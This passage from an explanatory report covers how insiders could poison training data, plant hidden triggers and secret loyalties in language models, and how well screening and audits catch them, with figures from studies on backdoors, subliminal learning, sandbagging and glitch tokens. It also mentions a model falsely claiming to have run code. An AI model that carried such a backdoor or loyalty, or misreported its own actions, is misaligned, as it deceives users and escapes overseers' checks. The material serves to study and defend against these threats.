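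Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

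Training on 250 poisoned documents reliably produced a working backdoor at every model size, while 100 never did. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

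Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that follows. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

The result also reduces the insider's advantage, because an outsider may be able to plant 250 documents on the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But outsiders can't be sure that a developer will collect their pages or that the filters will let them through. An insider who can edit the finished dataset has neither problem. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that small numbers of poisoned examples can also compromise the safety classifiers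 that screen users' requests.

### Why spot checks get weaker as datasets grow

If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows, their share has to shrink:

**Poisoned share = poisoned documents × average length ÷ size of dataset**

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The standard dataset was 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest:

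420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

If 250 documents were still enough in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, far larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, they would make up about 0.000004% of its tokens.

This is bad news for anyone who relies on spot checks. Suppose that the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones. The smaller dataset then has about 7 million documents and the larger one about 155 million. If N is the number of documents in the dataset and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 250 is:

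**Chance = 1 − (1 − 250/N)ⁿ**

A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents has about a 30% chance of seeing a poisoned one in the smaller dataset, but only 1.6% in the larger. The reviewer would have to read about 20,000 documents from the smaller dataset, or about 430,000 from the larger, to have an even chance.

Software can scan every document, but it can also flag harmless ones. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents in the larger dataset, staff would have to read about 1.5 million harmless documents to find 250 bad ones.

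The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a better disguised example might look harmless even when tested. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some small sets of poisoned examples could fail to produce a backdoor on their own, yet produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples apparently helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. A reviewer who tested the suspicious examples separately could therefore wrongly conclude that they were safe.

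### An insider in an otherwise normal training run

An insider might want to bias what a model tells everyone instead of planting a backdoor. In 2025 researchers at LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI, tested whether someone could do this during an otherwise normal training run.

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues imagined an insider who could edit the training data or the scoring instructions, and who knew what defences the company used. The insider's hidden goal was to give Google's open model Gemma-3-12B a bias in favour of turkeys or the United Kingdom, a harmless stand-in for something like a secret loyalty. The training run also had to achieve its legitimate goal of shortening the model's answers. The insider had to keep the bias hidden in both the data and the finished model, and preserve the model's general abilities.

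The researchers tried two ways of planting the bias. In fine-tuning, they instructed Gemma to love the target, had it write short answers, filtered out open references to the target, and trained the same model on what remained. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, they rewarded both brevity and praise of the target.

Before training, the model never named either target as its favourite, and preferred each in about 20% of comparisons. Draganov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model then named the target as its favourite more than 20% of the time or preferred it in more than 40% of comparisons. Both methods succeeded, but reinforcement learning needed 25% of the prompts to be poisoned and fine-tuning needed 75% of the examples. An outsider would struggle to supply that much of a company's fine-tuning data, but an employee who prepares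 the dataset could supply all of it.

The researchers then screened the data before training. One method had an AI judge look for suspicious themes, another looked for unusually frequent words, and another for unusual clusters of meaning. For comparison, they also removed a tenth of the examples at random. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each method removed:

| Screening method | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK |
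|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| AI judge | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% |
| Clusters of meaning | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% |

The figures for the UK under reinforcement learning are for prompts that the researchers wrote. No method stopped the fine-tuning attacks. Every example in those datasets was poisoned, so even a filter that caught 16% left the other 84%. In reinforcement learning, the defences worked clearly better than random removal only for turkeys. Ordinary data mentions turkeys much less often than the UK, which may have made the planted prompts easier to spot. The bias towards the UK also weakened after screening, but it weakened about as much after random removal, so the screening may not have caused the change.

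The filters were also hard to calibrate. When Draganov and colleagues set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of ordinary data, it flagged 77.6% of a clean dataset used to train models to refuse harmful requests.

The attacks did not fully meet the study's own constraints, because the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 points. A company that ran standard tests would probably notice the drop, though it might attribute it to the new, shorter answers. A follow-up paper, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), transferred similar biases between different model families despite data filtering. It found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

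### Subliminal learning

The fine-tuning attack in the LASR study was based on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything else, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

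The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, so training it to reproduce those numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher's other behaviour. Cloud and colleagues supported this explanation with a mathematical argument, and did not find the effect between models that started from different weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the transfer as the student learning a steering vector from the teacher's output. In its experiments, preferences that a steering vector could not produce directly, such as those for raccoons and frogs, also did not transfer through the numbers.

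Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt. They trained one Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, under a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. An insider who used this method would have to predict the conditions in which customers would use the model.

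Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) overturned the claim about LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, where they tuned the training settings separately for each method. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA did so 87% of the time. Other ways of limiting how far training moves the weights also strengthened the effect, as did adding more number sequences. A developer who limits weight changes as a precaution may therefore strengthen hidden transfer.

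Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined how closely related the two models must be. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students that had learned from an unbiased one. The table covers their Pythia models, most of which had only 160 million weights. It gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student, and the median increase in the probability of naming that animal among those students:

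| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |

Shared ancestry is therefore not necessary, although the effect is usually much weaker without it. Transfer was much weaker even between two models that started with identical weights when they had been trained on the same data in a different order. There were exceptions, including one student model whose preference rose by 61 points despite different starting weights and data order.

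### Is knowing a model's ancestry an advantage?

Knowing which model another one descends from helps an attacker, but only in some cases. In their study of medical conversations, Huang and colleagues built imitation models from Llama-3 but attacked a model descended from Llama-1. For models that wrote only replies, this mismatch raised the error from about 7 points to about 20. At the true values of 30% and 70%, always guessing 50% would also give an error of 20 points, so the attack had become useless. For models that wrote whole conversations, using the wrong ancestor made little difference.

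With the right ancestor model, subliminal learning can have a strong effect instead of a faint one, but only a person who can get data into the training run can use it. That person could usually plant a behaviour more simply. The main benefit of subliminal learning would be concealment, because a reviewer who reads lists of numbers is unlikely to see anything wrong with them. The method is imprecise, however. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colours, and found that related traits often gained more than the trait the teacher had. An insider who wanted a model to favour one city might end up promoting related cities.

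Ancestry is also hard to keep secret. Developers of open models often state it, and Huang and colleagues cite research that used writing style to identify the public model behind an interface. A closed model's ancestry is harder to establish. Knowing only which company made it would not be enough, because the effect faded quickly between related models in experiments by Tang and colleagues.

Inside a company, teacher and student models may share the same base without anyone planning it. Anthropic says that Claude writes many kinds of data for training future Claude models. If a new model starts from the same base as the model that writes its data, a bias in the older model could pass to the newer one through text that looks harmless. An employee who can edit the older model's instructions could cause this, deliberately or by accident, without knowing which base either model started from.

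## Hidden triggers and secret loyalties

A backdoor is harder to notice than a bias, which anyone who uses the model might notice, because it has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Only the person who planted the backdoor needs to know the trigger.

### How a trigger gives exclusive control

Suppose an engineer plants a backdoor that makes a coding assistant add a security flaw whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Colleagues who test the assistant see an ordinary model, and so do its customers. Even if the company fires the engineer and closes all their accounts, the engineer can still sign up as a customer and type the phrase.

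In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a harmless backdoor of this sort into a small open model as a comparison for a more complicated experiment. When a prompt contained a sentence about being fed up with a sunset, the model declared its love for a particular politician. The trigger soon worked every time, and later in training only about 1% of prompts without it produced the declaration. Knowing the trigger therefore gave an insider an advantage of about 99 percentage points, compared with roughly 6 points for white-box access in the earlier comparison of attacks on models' refusals.

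That advantage lasts only while the trigger stays secret. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", who did not work at DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 learned from. Users could then get around the model's safety training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite this as an attack that has already happened outside the laboratory. Once a trigger like this becomes public, anyone can use it and the developer can start blocking it.

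### The size of the search

A tester who suspects a backdoor could try to guess the trigger. If it is a string of 20 random letters and digits, with capitals and small letters counted separately, each position has 62 possibilities:

**62²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³⁵ strings**

At a billion strings a second, trying them all would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years, more than a billion times the age of the universe. A million random guesses would have about a 1 in 7 × 10²⁹ chance of including the right one.

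Developers usually test models on realistic prompts rather than random strings. Good results on a million realistic prompts are evidence only about similar prompts, so more testing of the same kind makes the developer more confident about ordinary use but no closer to finding the trigger.

People may choose weaker triggers than this because they have to remember them. Four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10¹⁶ phrases, though testing them all at a thousand per second would still take about 300,000 years.

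The tester's best hope may be that the backdoor goes off by mistake. If the planted behaviour appears in 1% of responses to ordinary prompts, as it did in the sunset experiment, 300 prompts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The tester then has to recognise it, and a subtle flaw in a long piece of software is easier to miss than a declaration of love for a politician.

A trigger can also be a circumstance. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes exploitable flaws only when the surrounding software looks American. Nobody has to send the assistant a trigger phrase, so the backdoor can affect people its author never meets. But the developer's own tests are much more likely to set it off by accident than they would be with a secret phrase, especially if the developer is American.

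### As hard as forging a signature

These numbers rule out guessing. A cleverer search might find some backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that others defeat every efficient search, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate on the bank's test cases. But the company secretly sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the program always approves the loan.

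The company can do this with a digital signature, a method of proving who wrote a message. The signer has a private signing key. Anyone may have the matching verification key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The company adds a signature check to the loan program. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. The program makes its normal decision unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the company wants. Practically no honest application will have a valid signature.

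Suppose a tester without the signing key finds an application on which the backdoored program and the honest one disagree. The two programs differ only when the check accepts a signature, so the application must contain a valid one, which the tester has forged. Any efficient method of finding triggering inputs would therefore also be an efficient method of forging signatures, so no such method exists if forgery is infeasible.

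This backdoor is better for its author than a secret phrase, because anyone who learns the phrase can use it, while someone who sees several doctored loan applications still can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They also show how to rewrite any neural network so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged, so the bank could not remove the backdoor that way.

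A model's weights make a poor key, but a signature backdoor adds a proper one, and it belongs to whoever planted the backdoor.

### The black-box and white-box guarantees

A bank employee who read the loan program might well notice the signature check and ask what it was for, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to disguise it. The employee still couldn't find an application that would trigger it. The backdoor is therefore guaranteed to be undetectable only to black-box testers, who can run the program but can't read its code.

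A separate construction hides the backdoor from people who can read all the weights and the training data. It works on much simpler networks, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the final set. The company runs the agreed training program on the bank's data and changes only the random numbers, adding a faint pattern that serves as the key. Telling the altered numbers apart from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

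| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who can't detect it | Someone with black-box access | Someone with white-box access |
| Where it works | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, or sparse PCA is hard |
| Can someone who sees it used copy it? | No | Yes |

The last row shows a serious weakness of the random-number backdoor. Its owner triggers it by adding the key to an input, so anyone who has the input from before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could both resist copying and escape white-box detection.

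They also describe defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the results, which would drown out small changes. It would need to know roughly how small the changes were, and too much noise would make the program useless for honest applicants. Or it could demand mathematical proof that the company had trained the program correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

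All of this concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Training a language model adjusts all its layers, so the white-box theorem does not cover language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept. The signature idea is more general, and an engineer who controlled the software around a language model could presumably add a similar check, though other engineers might find the extra code.

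### Whether the results of 2026 weaken the theorem

The proofs depend on assumptions that nobody has proved, and 2026 was a bad year for assumptions of this kind.

The signature backdoor needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no algorithm can reverse in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this hypothesis held that the hardest cases of a famous logic problem take exponential time to solve. Cook (2026) describes a simpler refutation, which followed within a month, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

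Goldwasser and colleagues didn't rely on that hypothesis. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial, so one-way functions may exist even though the hypothesis is false. A proof that P equals NP, however, would rule them out.

One version of the white-box backdoor relies on the difficulty of finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions or more. On 30 November, Anthropic published quantum algorithms that solve some lattice problems faster than any previously known method. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithms exploit a special algebraic structure and help only when the lattice is extremely large. The backdoor theorem assumes that the problem is hard for arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure, so the new algorithms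 do not refute the assumption.

The practical threat is also remote. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that using the new method against today's lattice-based encryption would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, though the group expects the attack to improve. The other white-box version relies on sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few variables, and none of these results concerns that problem.

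Particular signature schemes can fail without affecting the theorem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher, working with Claude Mythos Preview, developed a much faster attack on one of them, HAWK. But the backdoor can use essentially any signature scheme, so its author could choose another. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, recommends hash-based cryptography as an alternative with less of the regular structure that AI might exploit. Ben-Sasson has spent years developing such methods and runs a company built on them, but hash-based schemes are still an option outside lattices.

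Unpublished results are harder to assess. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency's December warning to upgrade encryption. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a joint statement by government agencies that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat to cryptography". The theorem's assumptions look sound for now, but outsiders can't rule out that someone at an AI company knows otherwise.

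### What poisoned data can't hide

An insider who can edit the training data, but not the weights or the code, can't plant a signature backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves a version of this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. These labels mark which inputs should trigger the behaviour.

A backdoor works only if the model learns a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. If learning the rule is as hard as forging a cryptographic signature, the model can't learn it either, so the backdoor fails.

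Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the simpler rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as they got more examples. With the cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance. The proof doesn't cover attackers who design poisoned inputs around the key, or who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as in a 2024 construction that Kaneko cites.

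This result offers limited comfort because the defender must already have examples of the trigger. If the trigger is a single secret phrase, one example reveals it, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find that example among 7 × 10³⁵ strings. Kaneko says that even white-box access doesn't automatically provide examples, and that in practice they come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. So the result helps most after somebody has used the backdoor. It also suggests that the most durable backdoors require permission to change the weights, the code or the random numbers, and fewer employees have that permission than have access to data.

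### Secret loyalties

A model with a fixed trigger does something its author chose in advance, and only when somebody uses the trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) is about models that serve somebody more generally. It defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model.

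The loyalty has to be secret. A shopping assistant whose published rules tell it to recommend its owner's products is loyal, but customers can find out and complain. The loyalty also has to be deliberate, which makes Grok's habit of consulting its owner's views on some political questions hard to classify.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. The examples in this table are invented:

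| | The model takes a fixed action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates narrowly** | Adds a particular security flaw when it sees a code word | Does whatever would help the principal when it sees a code word |
| **Activates broadly** | Recommends the principal's company whenever someone asks about suppliers | Looks for ways to help the principal in every conversation |

The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor. Towards the bottom right, the principal needs less and less access. They don't have to send a code word, use the model or even know which conversations it is in. But they give up precise control, since they can't tell the model what to do on a particular day. The loyalty is also more likely to be discovered, because it affects many conversations and people have more chances to notice it.

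It is unclear how close anyone is to the bottom right corner. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that models did not yet have the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf without a trigger, but might soon. Judgements like this go out of date quickly. A capable model has already learned who the world's prominent politicians are and roughly what they want. Training would still have to make it act on that knowledge reliably in situations the training examples never covered, which may be much harder than teaching it a code word.

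### What knowledge is worth to an auditor

Lamerton and Roger built a loyalty near the narrow end of this range and measured how much an auditor had to know to find it. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to serve one unnamed politician. If a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved normally.

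In new test conversations that met these conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician.

The auditors had only black-box access and five levels of knowledge. They used five fixed tests. One simply asked the model about its loyalties. Others started a confession for the model to finish, opened a supposedly private scratchpad, removed the usual chat format, or had the model write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger ran each test 30 times per model and level, and checked every apparent success by hand. The table gives the success rate over all 150 attempts:

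| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Also what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus who the principal is | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. The activation condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

None of the 1,350 attempts at the first three levels succeeded. Knowing the principal's name helped a little. The best result for any one test at level 4 was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

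Oddly, knowing the principal helped the auditor somewhat, but knowing what activates the loyalty didn't help at all. The scoring may partly explain this, because an answer counted as a confession only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour, and at level 4 the auditor had already supplied the politician's name. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the original Qwen models, without the loyalty, scored 0% at every level. These tests also mostly prompt a model to describe its loyalty, and a model can learn to act in a certain way without learning to describe it.

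Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. At the first four levels, its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of the politician, and hand-checking found loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of the loyal models' conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor comparing it with its loyal version would have identified the wrong one as loyal.

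The original model presumably had weak safety training and encouraged extremists of any kind. To distinguish loyalty to one politician from a general willingness to encourage extremists, an auditor can repeat the test with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the fixed tests on the loyal 7-billion-parameter model, they detected loyalty in 18% of attempts for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

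This check is affordable for one suspect but not for a long list. Suppose an auditor has 200 possible principals, 100 possible activation conditions and a budget of 20 conversations for each combination:

**200 × 100 × 20 = 400,000 conversations**

An auditor who knew both secrets would need 20, plus a few dozen for comparison. Some researchers think loyalties will be easier to catch than other hidden goals, partly because the list of plausible principals is at least finite.

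### Access to the data, and to training

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 at random from each mixture. They asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. They didn't tell it about loyalties, politicians or activation conditions.

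| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The screener missed many of the poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12, so it gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But finding one is enough to start an investigation, so someone who had permission to read the data but no inside knowledge could do more than an outsider who knew the principal's name.

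These numbers are tiny, and the poison was easy to recognise because it encouraged political violence. In the LASR experiments, an AI judge mostly failed to detect the planted fondness for turkeys and the United Kingdom. A sample of 100 would also be far too small for a pretraining dataset.

Being allowed to train the model can also help. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which investigators looked for password-locked models, which do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password. The investigators classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could train the models. Training on one correct demonstration restored the locked models' full performance, but it sometimes improved normal models as well, so it was more reliable for removing locks than for identifying which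 models had them.

### From small models to frontier systems

The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger tested was fragile, so the zeros in their results shouldn't be read as the odds of catching one in a leading commercial model. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations like the training examples but less often in conversations that Petri improvised. In the three models trained on diluted data, Petri set it off in only 3 of 60 conversations, even with full information about the loyalty. Some audits may have failed because the loyalty didn't work, not because the model hid it well. A loyalty that worked more reliably would be more useful to its principal and perhaps also easier to find.

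A frontier model might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over, though the small models showed no sign of doing this. It might also be better at describing its own training, and so more likely to confess. At level 5, the fixed tests succeeded more often on the larger models, but three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

Lamerton and Roger added the loyalty in a final round of training and then tested the result. An insider at a large developer might have to plant it earlier, and it would then have to survive any later training. The company's auditors could run far more than 150 attempts. They could also examine the model's activations, which Lamerton and Roger expect to work better than questions alone.

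These experiments also don't test a loyalty in the bottom right corner of the table, where a model looks for its own opportunities. The three Qwen models learned one kind of response to one kind of user, so we can't tell from them whether an insider could give a frontier model a general wish to help someone, or what an auditor would need to know to find it.

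## Experience with a model's habits

People who use a model for months learn which wordings work, which inputs cause mistakes and how its answers change as a conversation gets longer. They learn this from its outputs, so they need only a chat window. Employees still have an advantage, because they can use a model before its release and may know why it behaves as it does.

### What a practised user knows

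Small differences in wording can matter a lot. In July 2026, within days of Claude Opus 5's release, a forum post called *Opus 5 Glitch Text* described a short, unfinished-looking prompt that made the model continue the user's message instead of answering it. Of the many readers who tried to repeat this, one succeeded only after changing the punctuation, and then got the effect about 70% of the time. Another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's chat app but succeeded through the interface for programmers. A third compared several accounts and concluded that some couldn't produce the effect at all. Someone who knew only roughly how the trick worked would probably have given up.

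Some habits appear only in long conversations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that Google's Gemma-3-27B tends to express what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges. A tester who asked one question at a time would miss this. The paper also discusses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Other researchers had found this habit through a large automated search, but the paper's own test prompts showed no sign of it.

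The value of practice is less clear. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, says that mastering them takes prolonged practice. But *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) found that a simple prompt structure can help people get better answers in fewer exchanges, and a beginner can copy a structure in a minute.

People can also easily mistake expertise in a subject for expertise with a model. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) compared prompts on 40 proof tasks. The model passed 9 with a basic prompt, 14 with an "engineer" prompt that helped it avoid failures in execution, and 9 with a "student" prompt that suggested a general direction. An "expert" prompt, which explained how the problem was constructed and how to solve it, raised the total to 22. Most of that gain came from knowing the mathematics, which an expert could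 do without ever having used the model. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, researchers would have to compare people who know the subject equally well but have used the same model for different lengths of time. Few such comparisons exist, so nobody can reliably estimate how much familiarity adds to the insider's advantage.

### Glitch tokens

Outsiders discovered one of the best-known families of odd reactions. Before a model reads a message, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Each token in the tokeniser's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns during training.

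Developers build a model's tokeniser before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. A string that is common in that collection may get its own token. If the developers then filter the training data more strictly, the string may hardly appear there, and training barely adjusts the token's embedding. The result is a glitch token, which the model has never learned to use.

Rumbelow and Watkins, two researchers on an AI safety training programme, came across the problem in early 2023 and described it in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. While sorting the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with nearly the same vocabulary as OpenAI's GPT-3, they kept finding the same strange strings near the centre of the set. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to other strings with evasions,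 insults or unrelated words.

They then asked that version to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and used ChatGPT to check the few thousand it seemed to get wrong, which left 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

Some of the strings also produced different answers on repeated attempts, even at a setting that should have made the answer the same every time. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected tiny rounding errors. People they called "GPT insiders" told them that such errors were known but rare, although OpenAI had not documented them. Outsiders, however, had found inputs that reliably triggered the problem. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have a fix.

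The same mismatch has since turned up in many other models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a systematic way to find tokens that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. Willison (2025) linked to a similar exploration of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 that worked by asking the models to repeat each token.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens still affect GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one example, a model correctly described an icon library when the user wrote "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the user left out the space. Across ten open models, an average of 14.9% of tokens failed at least one of three tests: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This standard is much looser than "truly weird", which applied to only about 0.3% of the older vocabulary, and many of the failures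 would never affect an ordinary user.

Outsiders can search for these tokens because developers often publish the tokeniser. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, for example, says that the tokeniser for its open models is public and extends the one used in GPT-4o and o4-mini. An employee with the training data could count how often each token appears in it and list the likely glitch tokens without prompting the model.

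Staff can also make an outsider's discovery worthless by fixing the flaw. The *GlitchPatch* method replaces each glitch token with smaller pieces that the model handles properly. It repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, without changing the model's weights.

### The case against black-box audits

An auditor who examines a model for a regulator or a customer has some of the same problems as a new user. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot solve these problems by sending prompts and reading answers.

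Their main argument is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, has to guess which ones matter, and may be misled if the guesses are poor. No number of good answers can rule out a bad behaviour, although one prompt that produces it proves that it exists. Black-box access also makes it hard to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. The model's own explanations can't resolve this, because they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

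Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, an auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the activations contain any sign of the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, and this is stronger evidence against flattery than many even-handed replies.

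"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Experienced employees already know much of this. An auditor who learns that a developer took a shortcut in training can start by checking for problems the shortcut may have caused.

*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, whose company does black-box audits, disputes the paper and calls it a "weird result" of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes its advantage that the auditor observes what the system would do in use. An auditor who reads only activations still has to work out whether they will affect an answer.

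### How AuditBench tested the tools

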